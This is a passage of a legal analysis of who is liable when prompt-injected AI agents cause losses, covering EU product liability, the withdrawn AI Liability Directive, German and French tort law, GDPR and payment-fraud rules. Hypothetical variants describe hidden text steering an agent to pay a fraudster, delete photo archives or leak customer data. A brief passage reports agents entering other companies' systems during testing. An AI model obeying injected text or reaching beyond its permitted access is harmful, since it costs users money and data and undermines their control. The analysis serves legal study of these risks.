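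The customers in variant C have a similar problem, because recital 24 also excludes privacy infringements and recital 20 distinguishes leaking data from destroying it. A customer could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury. The small firm cannot claim under the Directive, which compensates only natural persons. The customers' more promising claims are under data protection law and national rules on fault, which the Directive leaves intact.

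### When is an agent defective?

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect its safety.

Under Recital 31, foreseeable use includes foreseeable carelessness, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A user who approves the fortieth prompt of the day without reading it is in much the same position. The recital also states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor therefore gains little protection from a help page about prompt injection or an approval prompt that works mainly as a warning.

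Recital 32 of the directive comes close to describing prompt injection. A manufacturer that designs a product that can behave unexpectedly remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, and a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

Vendors can answer that the public is not entitled to expect complete immunity to malicious content, which OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both consider unlikely. Recital 32's example of a product made defective by a vulnerability is one that does not meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets such requirements for software, but most apply only from December 2027. Article 7 also prevents a court from finding a product defective *solely* because a better one exists. The Gray Swan scores alone would therefore not prove that a model is defective, although a court could treat a very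 large gap between models' scores as evidence of how much safety was achievable.

The consumer in variant B should therefore focus on the agent's design. People can reasonably expect a "clean-up" not to permanently erase a photo archive because of text in a stranger's file, particularly when the vendor could have kept deleted files for 30 days at little cost.

### What does the consumer have to prove?

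The consumer must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the vendor holds most of the evidence. Article 9 of the Directive therefore requires the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once the consumer has presented a plausible case. The consumer could ask for the log of the approval, the vendor's injection tests and figures on how often users approve deletions. The vendor can also request evidence, for example about whether the consumer had a backup. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

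The approval figures may not exist as a document. According to Recital 42, defendants may have to create one by compiling the available evidence. Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order this, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a party presents evidence that already exists. A Danish consumer may therefore find it easier than a Finnish one to show that the vendor's users approve nearly everything.

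Under Article 10, a court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. The consumer would argue that erasing photos on a stranger's instructions is also an obvious malfunction. The vendor would reply that the agent deleted exactly the folders the consumer had approved. Jones Day notes that Sweden's draft appears to allow the malfunction presumption even when the defendant disputes the malfunction.

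A court also presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it. Suppose again that a full prompt would have prevented only 37.5% of such losses. An American user would need evidence about their own behavior to show that it would probably have prevented their loss. Under Article 10, the court could presume that the summary prompt caused the loss, because lost files are a typical result of hiding which files the agent will delete. The vendor could try to rebut this with the same statistic, or more convincingly with records showing that this user approved everything within a second.

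Another presumption helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity. They need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and claimants who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The presumption fits a consumer who cannot reconstruct why the model followed the hidden text.

### Can a vendor argue that nobody could have known?

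Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11 of the Directive removes this defence if the defect results from software, an update or a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that can change its agent at any time will therefore rarely be able to use this defence. A vendor that leaves a dangerous vulnerability unrepaired can be liable for the resulting damage, even though the Directive does not require anyone to issue updates.

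Under the *development risk defence*, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. A vendor might concede that prompt injection is a well-known type of flaw but argue that nobody could have discovered the particular wording that misled its agent.

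That argument should fail, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and it does not cover a known defect that nobody can fix. The English High Court considered a similar problem under the 1985 rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). The blood authorities knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for a time had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. A vendor similarly knows that some text will defeat its agent, but not which text. The ruling does not bind EU courts, but the wording it interpreted is close to the new version.

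A completely new type of attack might qualify for the defence until somebody publishes it. The parties could then disagree about which date matters. Article 11 mentions both the product's release and the period when the manufacturer controlled it, while recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If the recital is the better guide, the vendor would lose the defence soon after the attack is published, because it still controls the agent.

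Member states may reject the defence. Finland proposes to keep rejecting it, according to its justice ministry (Justitieministeriet, 2026). Inside Privacy lists nine countries that are keeping the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's choice should make little difference to the running case, because prompt injection is so well known.

### The model provider's defence

A component manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the finished product's defect is due to that product's design or to instructions from the company that made it. In variant B, the model provider would point out that the vendor gave the agent the power to delete files permanently and designed the prompt that read "clean-up". That defence is strong if the model resists injection about as well as its rivals.

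The defence is weaker if the model follows instructions in hidden text many times more often than competing models do, because the consumer can then attribute the defect to the model as well. Britain's 1987 Act protects a component manufacturer only if the defect is *wholly* attributable to the finished product's design. The Directive omits "wholly", so a provider could argue that it escapes liability even if the vendor is only partly responsible. Courts should be slow to accept this argument because, under recital 53, victims should be able to claim from both companies when one builds the other's defective component into its product.

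### Does the Directive count a careless click against the user?

Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured user's own fault contributed to it. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, as whoever wrote the malicious content does.

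Suppose a court in variant B attributes 60% of the blame to the content author, 25% to the vendor and 15% to the user. In an American state that held the vendor liable only for its own share, the vendor would pay 750 of the 3,000. Under Article 13, it would owe 2,550, or the full 3,000 if the user were not at fault.

The calculation may vary between countries. A court that compared only the vendor and the user would put the user's share at 37.5% and award the user 1,875. The vendor could argue for this method on the ground that the author's conduct should not count. The user could answer that leaving the author out reduces what the vendor owes by 675, which defeats the purpose of the article. The text does not settle which method is correct.

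It is also unclear whether approving a summary prompt counts as negligence. Recital 55 gives the example of a victim who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. If the prompt let users open a list of the folders, vendors can argue that a user who didn't check it likewise neglected a simple precaution the vendor offered. Article 13 does not require the user to have known about the defect. A person who lets software erase files without finding out which ones has arguably taken an unreasonable risk, especially if they have no backup.

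Users can argue the opposite from the same example. An update notice tells people to act, and installing the update solves the problem, whereas a prompt that reads only "clean-up" gives no warning and no way to fix anything. Users can add that recital 31 expects manufacturers to anticipate lapses of concentration. Counting the same lapse against the user under Article 13 would remove some of the protection that Article 7 gives.

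Article 13 applies only when a product is defective, so the European Parliament and Council must have expected some users to be at fault despite the defect. This is the vendor's best argument, but it shows only that carelessness can count, not that the user was careless in approving this action. If the user had nothing more to read, their compensation should not be reduced. A small reduction would be reasonable if the list of folders was one click away and the prompt mentioned permanent deletion.

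National courts largely decide questions of fault, so identical clicks may have different consequences in different countries until the EU's Court of Justice gives guidance. Article 13 also covers the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible, so a parent might lose part of the compensation because a child pressed "approve".

### Sharing the bill and excluding liability

If the vendor and the model provider are both liable, Article 12 of the Directive makes them jointly and severally liable. Whichever company pays the consumer can then seek a contribution from the other under national law, subject to any contract between them.

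Article 12 also lets a small software company agree in advance that a manufacturer using its component will not seek this contribution. That could protect a two-person firm that supplies a file-deletion tool, but not a large model provider. Germany's and Slovakia's drafts omit the rule, according to Inside Privacy. The German government considers it unnecessary because of existing contract law.

Under Article 15, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so a clause restricting liability to one month's subscription has no effect on the consumer's claim for 3,000. National law cannot cap that liability either. But Article 15 protects only claims under the Directive, so the consumer in variant A would still have to challenge the vendor's limit as an unfair term.

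### What happens to agents released before 9 December 2026?

Products on the EU market before that date remain under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software or lost data and exclude property damage below €500. The new Directive originally applied to products released after 9 December and the old one to products released before 9 December, so neither covered products released on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

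Many agents already on the market will receive updates after the new rules take effect. Jones Day warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under those rules. An ordinary update should not be enough, because under recital 39 of the Directive a product counts as new only if someone has substantially modified it and then supplied it again. Software updates fall under the same principle in recital 40.

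Article 4 leaves the definition of a substantial modification to product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, an update counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The update must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk.

A routine bug fix would not qualify, but giving a chatbot the power to delete files probably would. A new model is harder to classify. If it is much more capable but follows hidden instructions less often, it may change the agent's performance without increasing the risk, so the agent could stay under the old rules. A vendor that listed future features in its initial risk assessment could also argue that it had foreseen them.

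Subscriptions also make it hard to tell when an agent was placed on the market, which means made available in the EU for the first time. Suppose someone signs up in January 2027 for an agent that has been online since 2025. The vendor would say that it was placed on the market in 2025. The subscriber could reply that the agent is like a new car of an old model, since each car is placed on the market separately. Consumers will need to know which version of the agent deleted their files and when the vendor released it.

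### Which countries have adopted the new rules?

A directive requires governments to change their national law, and a consumer generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The consumer's claim in variant B therefore depends partly on whether their country has made the required changes.

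By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law and twelve other countries had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that people in Germany can claim for lost data under the new rules, which start on 9 December.

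Other countries are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's public consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A consumer there might eventually obtain compensation from the state for its delay, but recovering the 3,000 that way would be slow. The Swedish government introduced its bill on 15 October, and the parliament, Sveriges riksdag, scheduled the vote for 25 November. The bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline.

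*Arbetsgruppens betänkande om produktansvar* (Päivärinne, 2026) reports that Finland's working group proposed starting the new rules on time. However, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that the Finnish and Swedish drafts depart from the Directive by omitting the word "excessive" from its rule on excessive difficulties. Claimants in those countries might therefore obtain a presumption more easily. Article 3 forbids stricter or more lenient national rules unless the Directive allows them. The Directive allows Finland to reject the development risk defence, but Reed Smith notes that it does not expressly permit changing the threshold for the presumption. Courts may have to decide whether the change is lawful. The effect on variant B may be small, because recital 48 already makes it fairly easy to show excessive difficulties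 in a claim about AI.

Sweden's draft also leaves compliance with mandatory safety requirements out of its test for a defect. This could narrow manufacturers' liability, since breaking a safety rule is one of the clearest ways to show that a product is defective. Faegre Drinker nevertheless concludes that the draft as a whole broadens their liability.

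## What did the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive leave to national law?

The Product Liability Directive covers the deleted photos in variant B, but not the lost payment in variant A or, in most respects, the leaked data in variant C. To recover those losses from a careless company, victims rely mainly on their own country's law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

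### What the proposal would have changed

According to Recital 3 of the proposal, in a version from the Council of the EU (2024), causation can become almost impossible to prove when an opaque AI system comes between the careless act and the damage. The proposal's articles, which appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have helped victims in two ways.

Article 3 would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Victims would have had to present facts that made their claim plausible, and those who had not yet sued would have had to ask the company for the evidence first. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise.

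Article 4 would have made courts presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. The victim would still have had to establish the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output and prove that the output led to the damage. Only a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage would have counted as fault. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only when the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

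### Whom it would have helped in the running case

The disclosure rule would not have helped anyone in the running case. The proposal used the definition of "high-risk" from the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation. That definition covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but an agent that pays bills, tidies files or sends messages is not normally high-risk.

The presumption would have helped with some faults but not others. If a model provider had carelessly failed to train its model against injections, a court could have presumed that this led the model to propose paying the fraudster. But if the fault was the tool vendor's summary prompt, the consumer would still have had to prove that a fuller prompt would have stopped them from approving the payment, because the model would have proposed it whatever the screen displayed.

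Recital 15 was another obstacle because it excluded damage caused by "a human assessment followed by a human act" if the AI system had only provided information or advice. A vendor would argue that this exactly describes a user's approval. The consumer could answer that the agent also carried out the payment, and that a prompt reading "Pay invoice 4471" left nothing to assess. The recital's reasoning also supports the consumer. Its premise is that causation is easy to prove when no AI output comes between the human fault and the damage, but any fault in the vendor's prompt design came before the agent's output. If the prompt had shown the payment's full details, the vendor's argument would be much stronger.

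The customers in variant C had the most to gain from the proposal, because it covered only non-contractual claims and they have no contract with the vendor or the model provider. They could also have pointed to data security duties, which exist to prevent leaks. But recital 10 left contributory fault and the division of liability between several wrongdoers to national law, so even if the proposal had passed, the same careless click could have reduced compensation by different amounts in different countries.

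### How the proposal failed

The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, so the Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 was already a compromise. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, lawmakers suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act. A study for Parliament, published on 19 September 2024, recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI and other software, and turning the directive into a software liability regulation. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, it would have reduced the differences between countries. The wider scope would also have covered the agents in the running case.

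The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the proposal in Parliament, disagreed. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that he and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei asked the Commission for an updated version. In July, another study for Parliament concluded that high-risk AI needed its own strict liability rules, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

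The Commission formally withdrew the proposed directive on 6 October 2025, saying that governments were unlikely to agree on it. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### Should the EU try again?

The argument resumed in 2026 after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during testing. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in the summer. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

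Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Shortly before the debate, Benifei had argued that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

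Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force, and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had said repeatedly that month that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

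Benifei has the better argument about compensation. The AI Act may prevent some losses, but any fine goes to the authorities, and the consumer in variant A is still missing 8,000. Síkela's account of the Council's reluctance explains why the proposal failed but does not show that victims can do without it. The charger comparison gives less support for reviving the 2022 proposal, because it is an argument for strict liability and the proposal required proof of fault. The Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger. The gap is wider for companies such as Hugging Face, which cannot claim under that directive.

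The parties do not fully agree. In the same debate, Voss called for international inspections of AI, with liability requirements. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a new liability law by early December.

### Proving fault in Germany and France

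Without the directive, national tort law still governs fault-based claims over AI, as Baker McKenzie notes. The results can differ considerably between countries such as Germany and France.

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects a person's life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not money as such. The consumer in variant A therefore has no ordinary negligence claim against the model provider. Section 823(2) allows a claim if the defendant broke a law intended to protect people like the victim. Section 826 covers intentional harm contrary to good morals, so it would apply to the content author. In 1995, a Karlsruhe appeal court ruled that deleting data can damage the owner's property in the disk. That may help in variant B, but a consumer who keeps photos in the cloud doesn't own the disk.

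Article 1240 of the French Civil Code is much broader. It requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, including lost money. The consumer in variant A could therefore sue the model provider if they could prove that it was careless. French law generally requires parties to a contract to use contract law against each other, so the consumer's claim against the tool vendor would be contractual.

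A contract claim against the vendor is also the consumer's best option in Germany, because it covers financial loss. The consumer has to prove that the vendor broke a contractual duty, such as a duty to show where the money would go. Section 280 then presumes that the vendor was at fault unless the vendor proves otherwise.

The two countries may also treat causation differently. Suppose again that a full prompt would have prevented only 37.5% of such losses. German judges must normally be convinced that the breach caused the loss, and this statistic would not be enough. But in 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice required investment advisers who had withheld information to prove that the client would have invested anyway. If a court extended that rule to approval prompts, the vendor would have to prove that this consumer would have approved the action even after seeing the full details.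 If the vendor could not prove this, it would owe the 8,000, less any reduction for the consumer's carelessness.

French courts often treat a failure to inform as the *loss of a chance* to avoid the harm, and award a corresponding part of the loss. On the same figures, the consumer would receive 3,000, again subject to a reduction for their own fault. Both rules address the effect of missing information on a person's decision, which the presumption in the withdrawn directive did not. No court appears to have applied either rule to an approval prompt.

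French law is less favourable to the customers in variant C in one respect. They may rely on the vendor's breach of its contract with the small firm as a fault towards them, but France's highest civil court held in 2024 that third parties who do this can be bound by the contract's limits on liability. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at 6,000, the customers would do better to prove a fault that does not depend on the contract.

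### Compensation for leaked customer data

The customers in variant C have a stronger claim under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. The small firm is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data. The tool vendor is probably a *processor*, which handles data on the firm's behalf, and the model provider may be one too.

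The firm escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Two decisions of the EU's Court of Justice make that difficult. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), hackers had stolen taxpayers' data from a Bulgarian agency. The court held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate and could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the leak. In *juris* (2024), it held that a company could not escape liability by blaming the mistake of someone working under its authority. The firm therefore cannot escape liability merely by pointing to the content author's crime or the employee's approval of the agent's action.

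The employee's mistake does not automatically prove an infringement either. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), shop staff gave one customer's documents to another. The Court of Justice held that this error alone did not show that the shop's security measures were inadequate. The firm in variant C would have a reasonable defence if it had restricted the agent's access to customer records and used full prompts, but a poor one if it had let the agent read strangers' emails and send those records anywhere.

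A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as keeping data secure, or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. A vendor whose agent could send customer records on a stranger's instructions may well have broken the security duty. If both companies are responsible, each is liable to the customers for the full 40,000, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. The customers must still prove that they suffered damage and that the infringement caused it. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so customers that are companies must rely on national law.

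### Are the AI Act's oversight duties evidence of fault?

A victim who has to prove fault needs a standard of careful conduct, and the AI Act contains one for human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, refuse it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

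These duties do not yet apply. Amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council gave the amendments final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Even after those dates, the duties will not apply to the companies in the running case, because their agents are not high-risk. A claimant could still cite Article 14 as evidence of what competent designers know about oversight. A screen that reads only "Pay invoice 4471" does not let anyone interpret what the agent is about to do. The vendor would answer that lawmakers deliberately exempted ordinary software from these duties. That should defeat an argument that the vendor broke the AI Act, but it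 does not show that the vendor designed the prompt carefully.

The duties could matter more for high-risk agents in Germany. If a court classified Article 14 of the AI Act as a law intended to protect individuals, its breach could support a claim for purely financial loss under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code. German courts have not yet settled whether it is such a law.

### Does it matter that users could have checked?

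A German regional court has rejected the argument that a company is not responsible for AI-generated statements because users can check them. Its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI summaries in Google's search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary wrongly associated the publisher with subscription traps. None of the pages it linked to made that connection. The publisher complained in February, but a similar summary appeared eight days later.

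The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google offered the AI and only Google could influence how it worked. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people are not normally excused for a statement just because others can disprove it. The summary was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check. The judges added that the summary would be much less useful if people had to verify every link.

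That reasoning fits a summary prompt well. "Pay invoice 4471" is also a self-contained statement by software the vendor controls, and an agent loses much of its value if the user has to redo its work. The comparison is weaker for a full prompt, which gives the user the information needed to check and asks for a decision. The court also relied heavily on the false claims appearing in none of Google's sources. In variant A, the false bank details do come from the invoice, so the vendor could argue that its agent merely passed on someone else's lie. But a summary prompt leaves those details out and shows the user only the agent's own words.

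The ruling helps the customers in variant C more than the consumers in variants A and B. The publisher was an outsider whose reputation suffered because other people read the summary, much as the customers suffer because an employee approved a message. Neither the publisher nor the customers could have prevented the harm by checking. A consumer who approves a payment could have checked it, at least in part, and German law allows a court to reduce damages for the victim's own fault. The Munich judges had no reason to consider such a reduction because they issued an interim injunction and awarded no damages. An interim injunction does not require proof of fault, but a claim for the lost 8,000 normally does.

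Other courts may not follow the decision. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker considers the Berlin approach arguably more realistic, though the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not defamation.

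In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) would extend the Munich approach to agents that act. He argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, as it would a human employee. That principle works well for a company's chatbot but is harder to apply to variant A, because the vendor offers the agent and the consumer sends it to pay the bill. Schneier raises this difficulty when he asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases its customers don't want.

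## Who pays when a customer is tricked into approving a payment?

Long before Schneier asked his question about Visa, banks and their customers were arguing over who should pay when a stranger deceives a customer into approving a payment. The rules that resulted from those decades of argument apply directly to variant A. Under them, the consumer would probably recover almost all of the 8,000 in Britain and nothing in the EU or the United States.

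### Authorised and unauthorised payments

A payment is *authorised* if the account holder consented to it in the form agreed with the bank, for example by entering a code in the bank's app. It is *unauthorised* if someone else made it without permission, as when a thief uses a stolen password. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment. If the payment was authorised, the bank followed the customer's instructions, so the customer bears the loss unless a special rule applies. In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a fraudster deceives customers into sending the money themselves.

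The distinction depends on who gave the instruction, and usually not on how well that person understood it. This is harsher than tort law, where a misrepresentation can invalidate consent.

With an agent, it is harder to say what the instruction was. The consumer in variant A clicks "approve" on the vendor's screen, and the vendor's software then contacts the bank. If the consumer also confirms the payment in the bank's own app, the payment is almost certainly authorised. If the agent logs in with the consumer's password, the consumer can argue that they never gave the bank consent, but the bank may answer that sharing the password was grossly negligent. Consumers rarely succeed against a bank by arguing that they agreed to pay only their supplier, because most victims of APP fraud could say something similar.

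### Britain makes the banks pay

The leading British case is *Philipp v Barclays* (2023). In 2018 Fiona Philipp told Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates because she and her husband believed they were helping the authorities investigate a fraud. Criminals took the money. She argued that the bank should have noticed the signs of fraud and held the payments back. The Court of Appeal thought a bank could owe such a duty, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes Lord Leggatt, who called the bank's duty to carry out its customer's instructions "strict".

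Philipp had relied on the *Quincecare* duty, which requires a bank to hold back a payment if it has reason to believe the person giving the order is defrauding the customer, typically a director emptying a company's account. The Supreme Court treated this duty as an application of ordinary agency law, according to Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment*, so it did not help a customer who had given the order herself. A similar argument might help a user whose AI agent sends a payment order on its own, if the bank can see signs that someone has hijacked the agent. But the software is not an agent in the legal sense, and in variant A the consumer approved the payment.

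The decision matters much less for payments made since 7 October 2024, when British payment firms became legally required to reimburse most victims of APP fraud. The customer's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, though it may deduct an excess of up to £100. It recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It covers bank transfers between British accounts, but not card payments or transfers abroad.

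Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, defines an APP scam as one in which someone deceives a consumer into authorising a payment. One kind is a payment that goes to someone other than the person the consumer meant to pay. Variant A fits that well. The consumer falsely believed the money was going to the supplier, and the fraudster caused that belief. A bank might object that the fraudster deceived only the software, since the consumer never saw the hidden text, but that objection should fail because the consumer was still deceived about who would be paid.

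The bank can refuse a refund if the customer failed to meet a *standard of caution* through gross negligence. The standard requires customers to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to involve the police when required. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and showing that a customer approved "Pay invoice 4471" without looking further should be far from enough.

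Bank warnings could complicate refunds. British banks check whether the name entered for a payee matches the name on the account, and a false account number will often trigger a mismatch warning. A consumer who sees the warning and ignores it risks losing the refund. If the agent receives the warning and carries on without showing it to anyone, the consumer had no chance to heed it. A bank could still argue that a customer who lets software operate the account must accept how the software handles warnings. The better answer is that a standard about the consumer's own caution should depend on what the consumer saw.

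In the scheme's first 18 months, victims got back 88% of their losses on eligible claims, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. The 88% excludes claims outside the scheme, such as disputes over the quality of goods. Frontier Economics used a broader measure of scam losses and found that the share reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Reimbursement rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, though part of that range reflects how they recorded their data. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

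### The EU refunds victims only if the fraudster posed as their bank

The current EU rules, from the second Payment Services Directive of 2015, are generous to customers over unauthorised payments. In October 2026 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Polish customer who had typed her login details into a fake copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The court ruled in *Payment services* (2026) that the bank had to refund her immediately, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent. The bank could then try to recover the money from her, but it would have to prove gross negligence. A bank can withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

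The directive provides no comparable refund for a payment the customer authorised. Under the directive, a bank has also generally executed an order correctly if it sends the money to the account number on the order, even if that number belongs to the wrong person.

Two safeguards may stop the payment in variant A. Under the directive's security rules, a customer who confirms an online payment must normally be able to see the amount and the payee. An €8,000 transfer to a new account should therefore bring up a bank screen showing some of the details missing from the vendor's summary prompt. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account number, and a bank that fails to do so must refund a payment that reaches the wrong payee as a result. But if the bank reports a mismatch and the customer proceeds, the customer generally bears the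 loss.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the directive. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is listed for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably from autumn 2028.

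Article 59 would require banks to refund some authorised payments. If a fraudster pretends to be the consumer's bank, using channels such as its phone number or email address, the bank would have to refund the full amount unless the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The consumer would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police. The fraudster in variant A posed as a supplier, so Article 59 would not require a refund. Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024) records an April 2024 version that would have covered anyone posing as "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature". A consumer could have argued that a supplier was such an entity, at least if the fraudster had misused the supplier's name or email address.

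Lawmakers knew the refund rules would leave out some victims. In Recital 79 of the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU, they accept that a customer may authorise a payment on "manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent". But they argue that refunding every fraudulent payment would cost too much and might make customers less vigilant.

The consumer's best argument under the new regulation rests on Article 49, under which a payment will not count as authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. The consumer would argue that the content author modified the payment by replacing the supplier's account number. The bank would argue that the false number was already in the order when the consumer approved it, so nobody changed anything afterwards. The bank's reading seems more natural, since otherwise many ordinary invoice frauds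 would become unauthorised payments and the narrow limits of Article 59 would lose much of their purpose. But a consumer who saw only a summary prompt, with no later screen from the bank, could reasonably reply that they had consented to no account number at all, so the only account they could have had in mind was the supplier's.

The tool vendor may be at greater risk from the rules on *payment initiation services*, which start a payment from a customer's account at another firm. An agent that sends payment orders to a customer's bank looks a lot like such a service. Providers of these services need a licence, and Article 46 forbids them to change the payee. If the payment was unauthorised and the vendor was responsible, the consumer's bank would refund the consumer and then recover the money from the vendor. A vendor might avoid the rules by working through a licensed partner.

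The new regulation is worse for customers than the Polish ruling in one respect. A bank that has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence will be able to investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding an unauthorised payment. But recital 82 lists the novelty and complexity of the fraud among the facts to consider, which should help someone tricked by hidden text.

### In the United States, the consumer usually bears the loss

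Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days loses at most $50, and the bank cannot increase that amount even if the consumer was careless.

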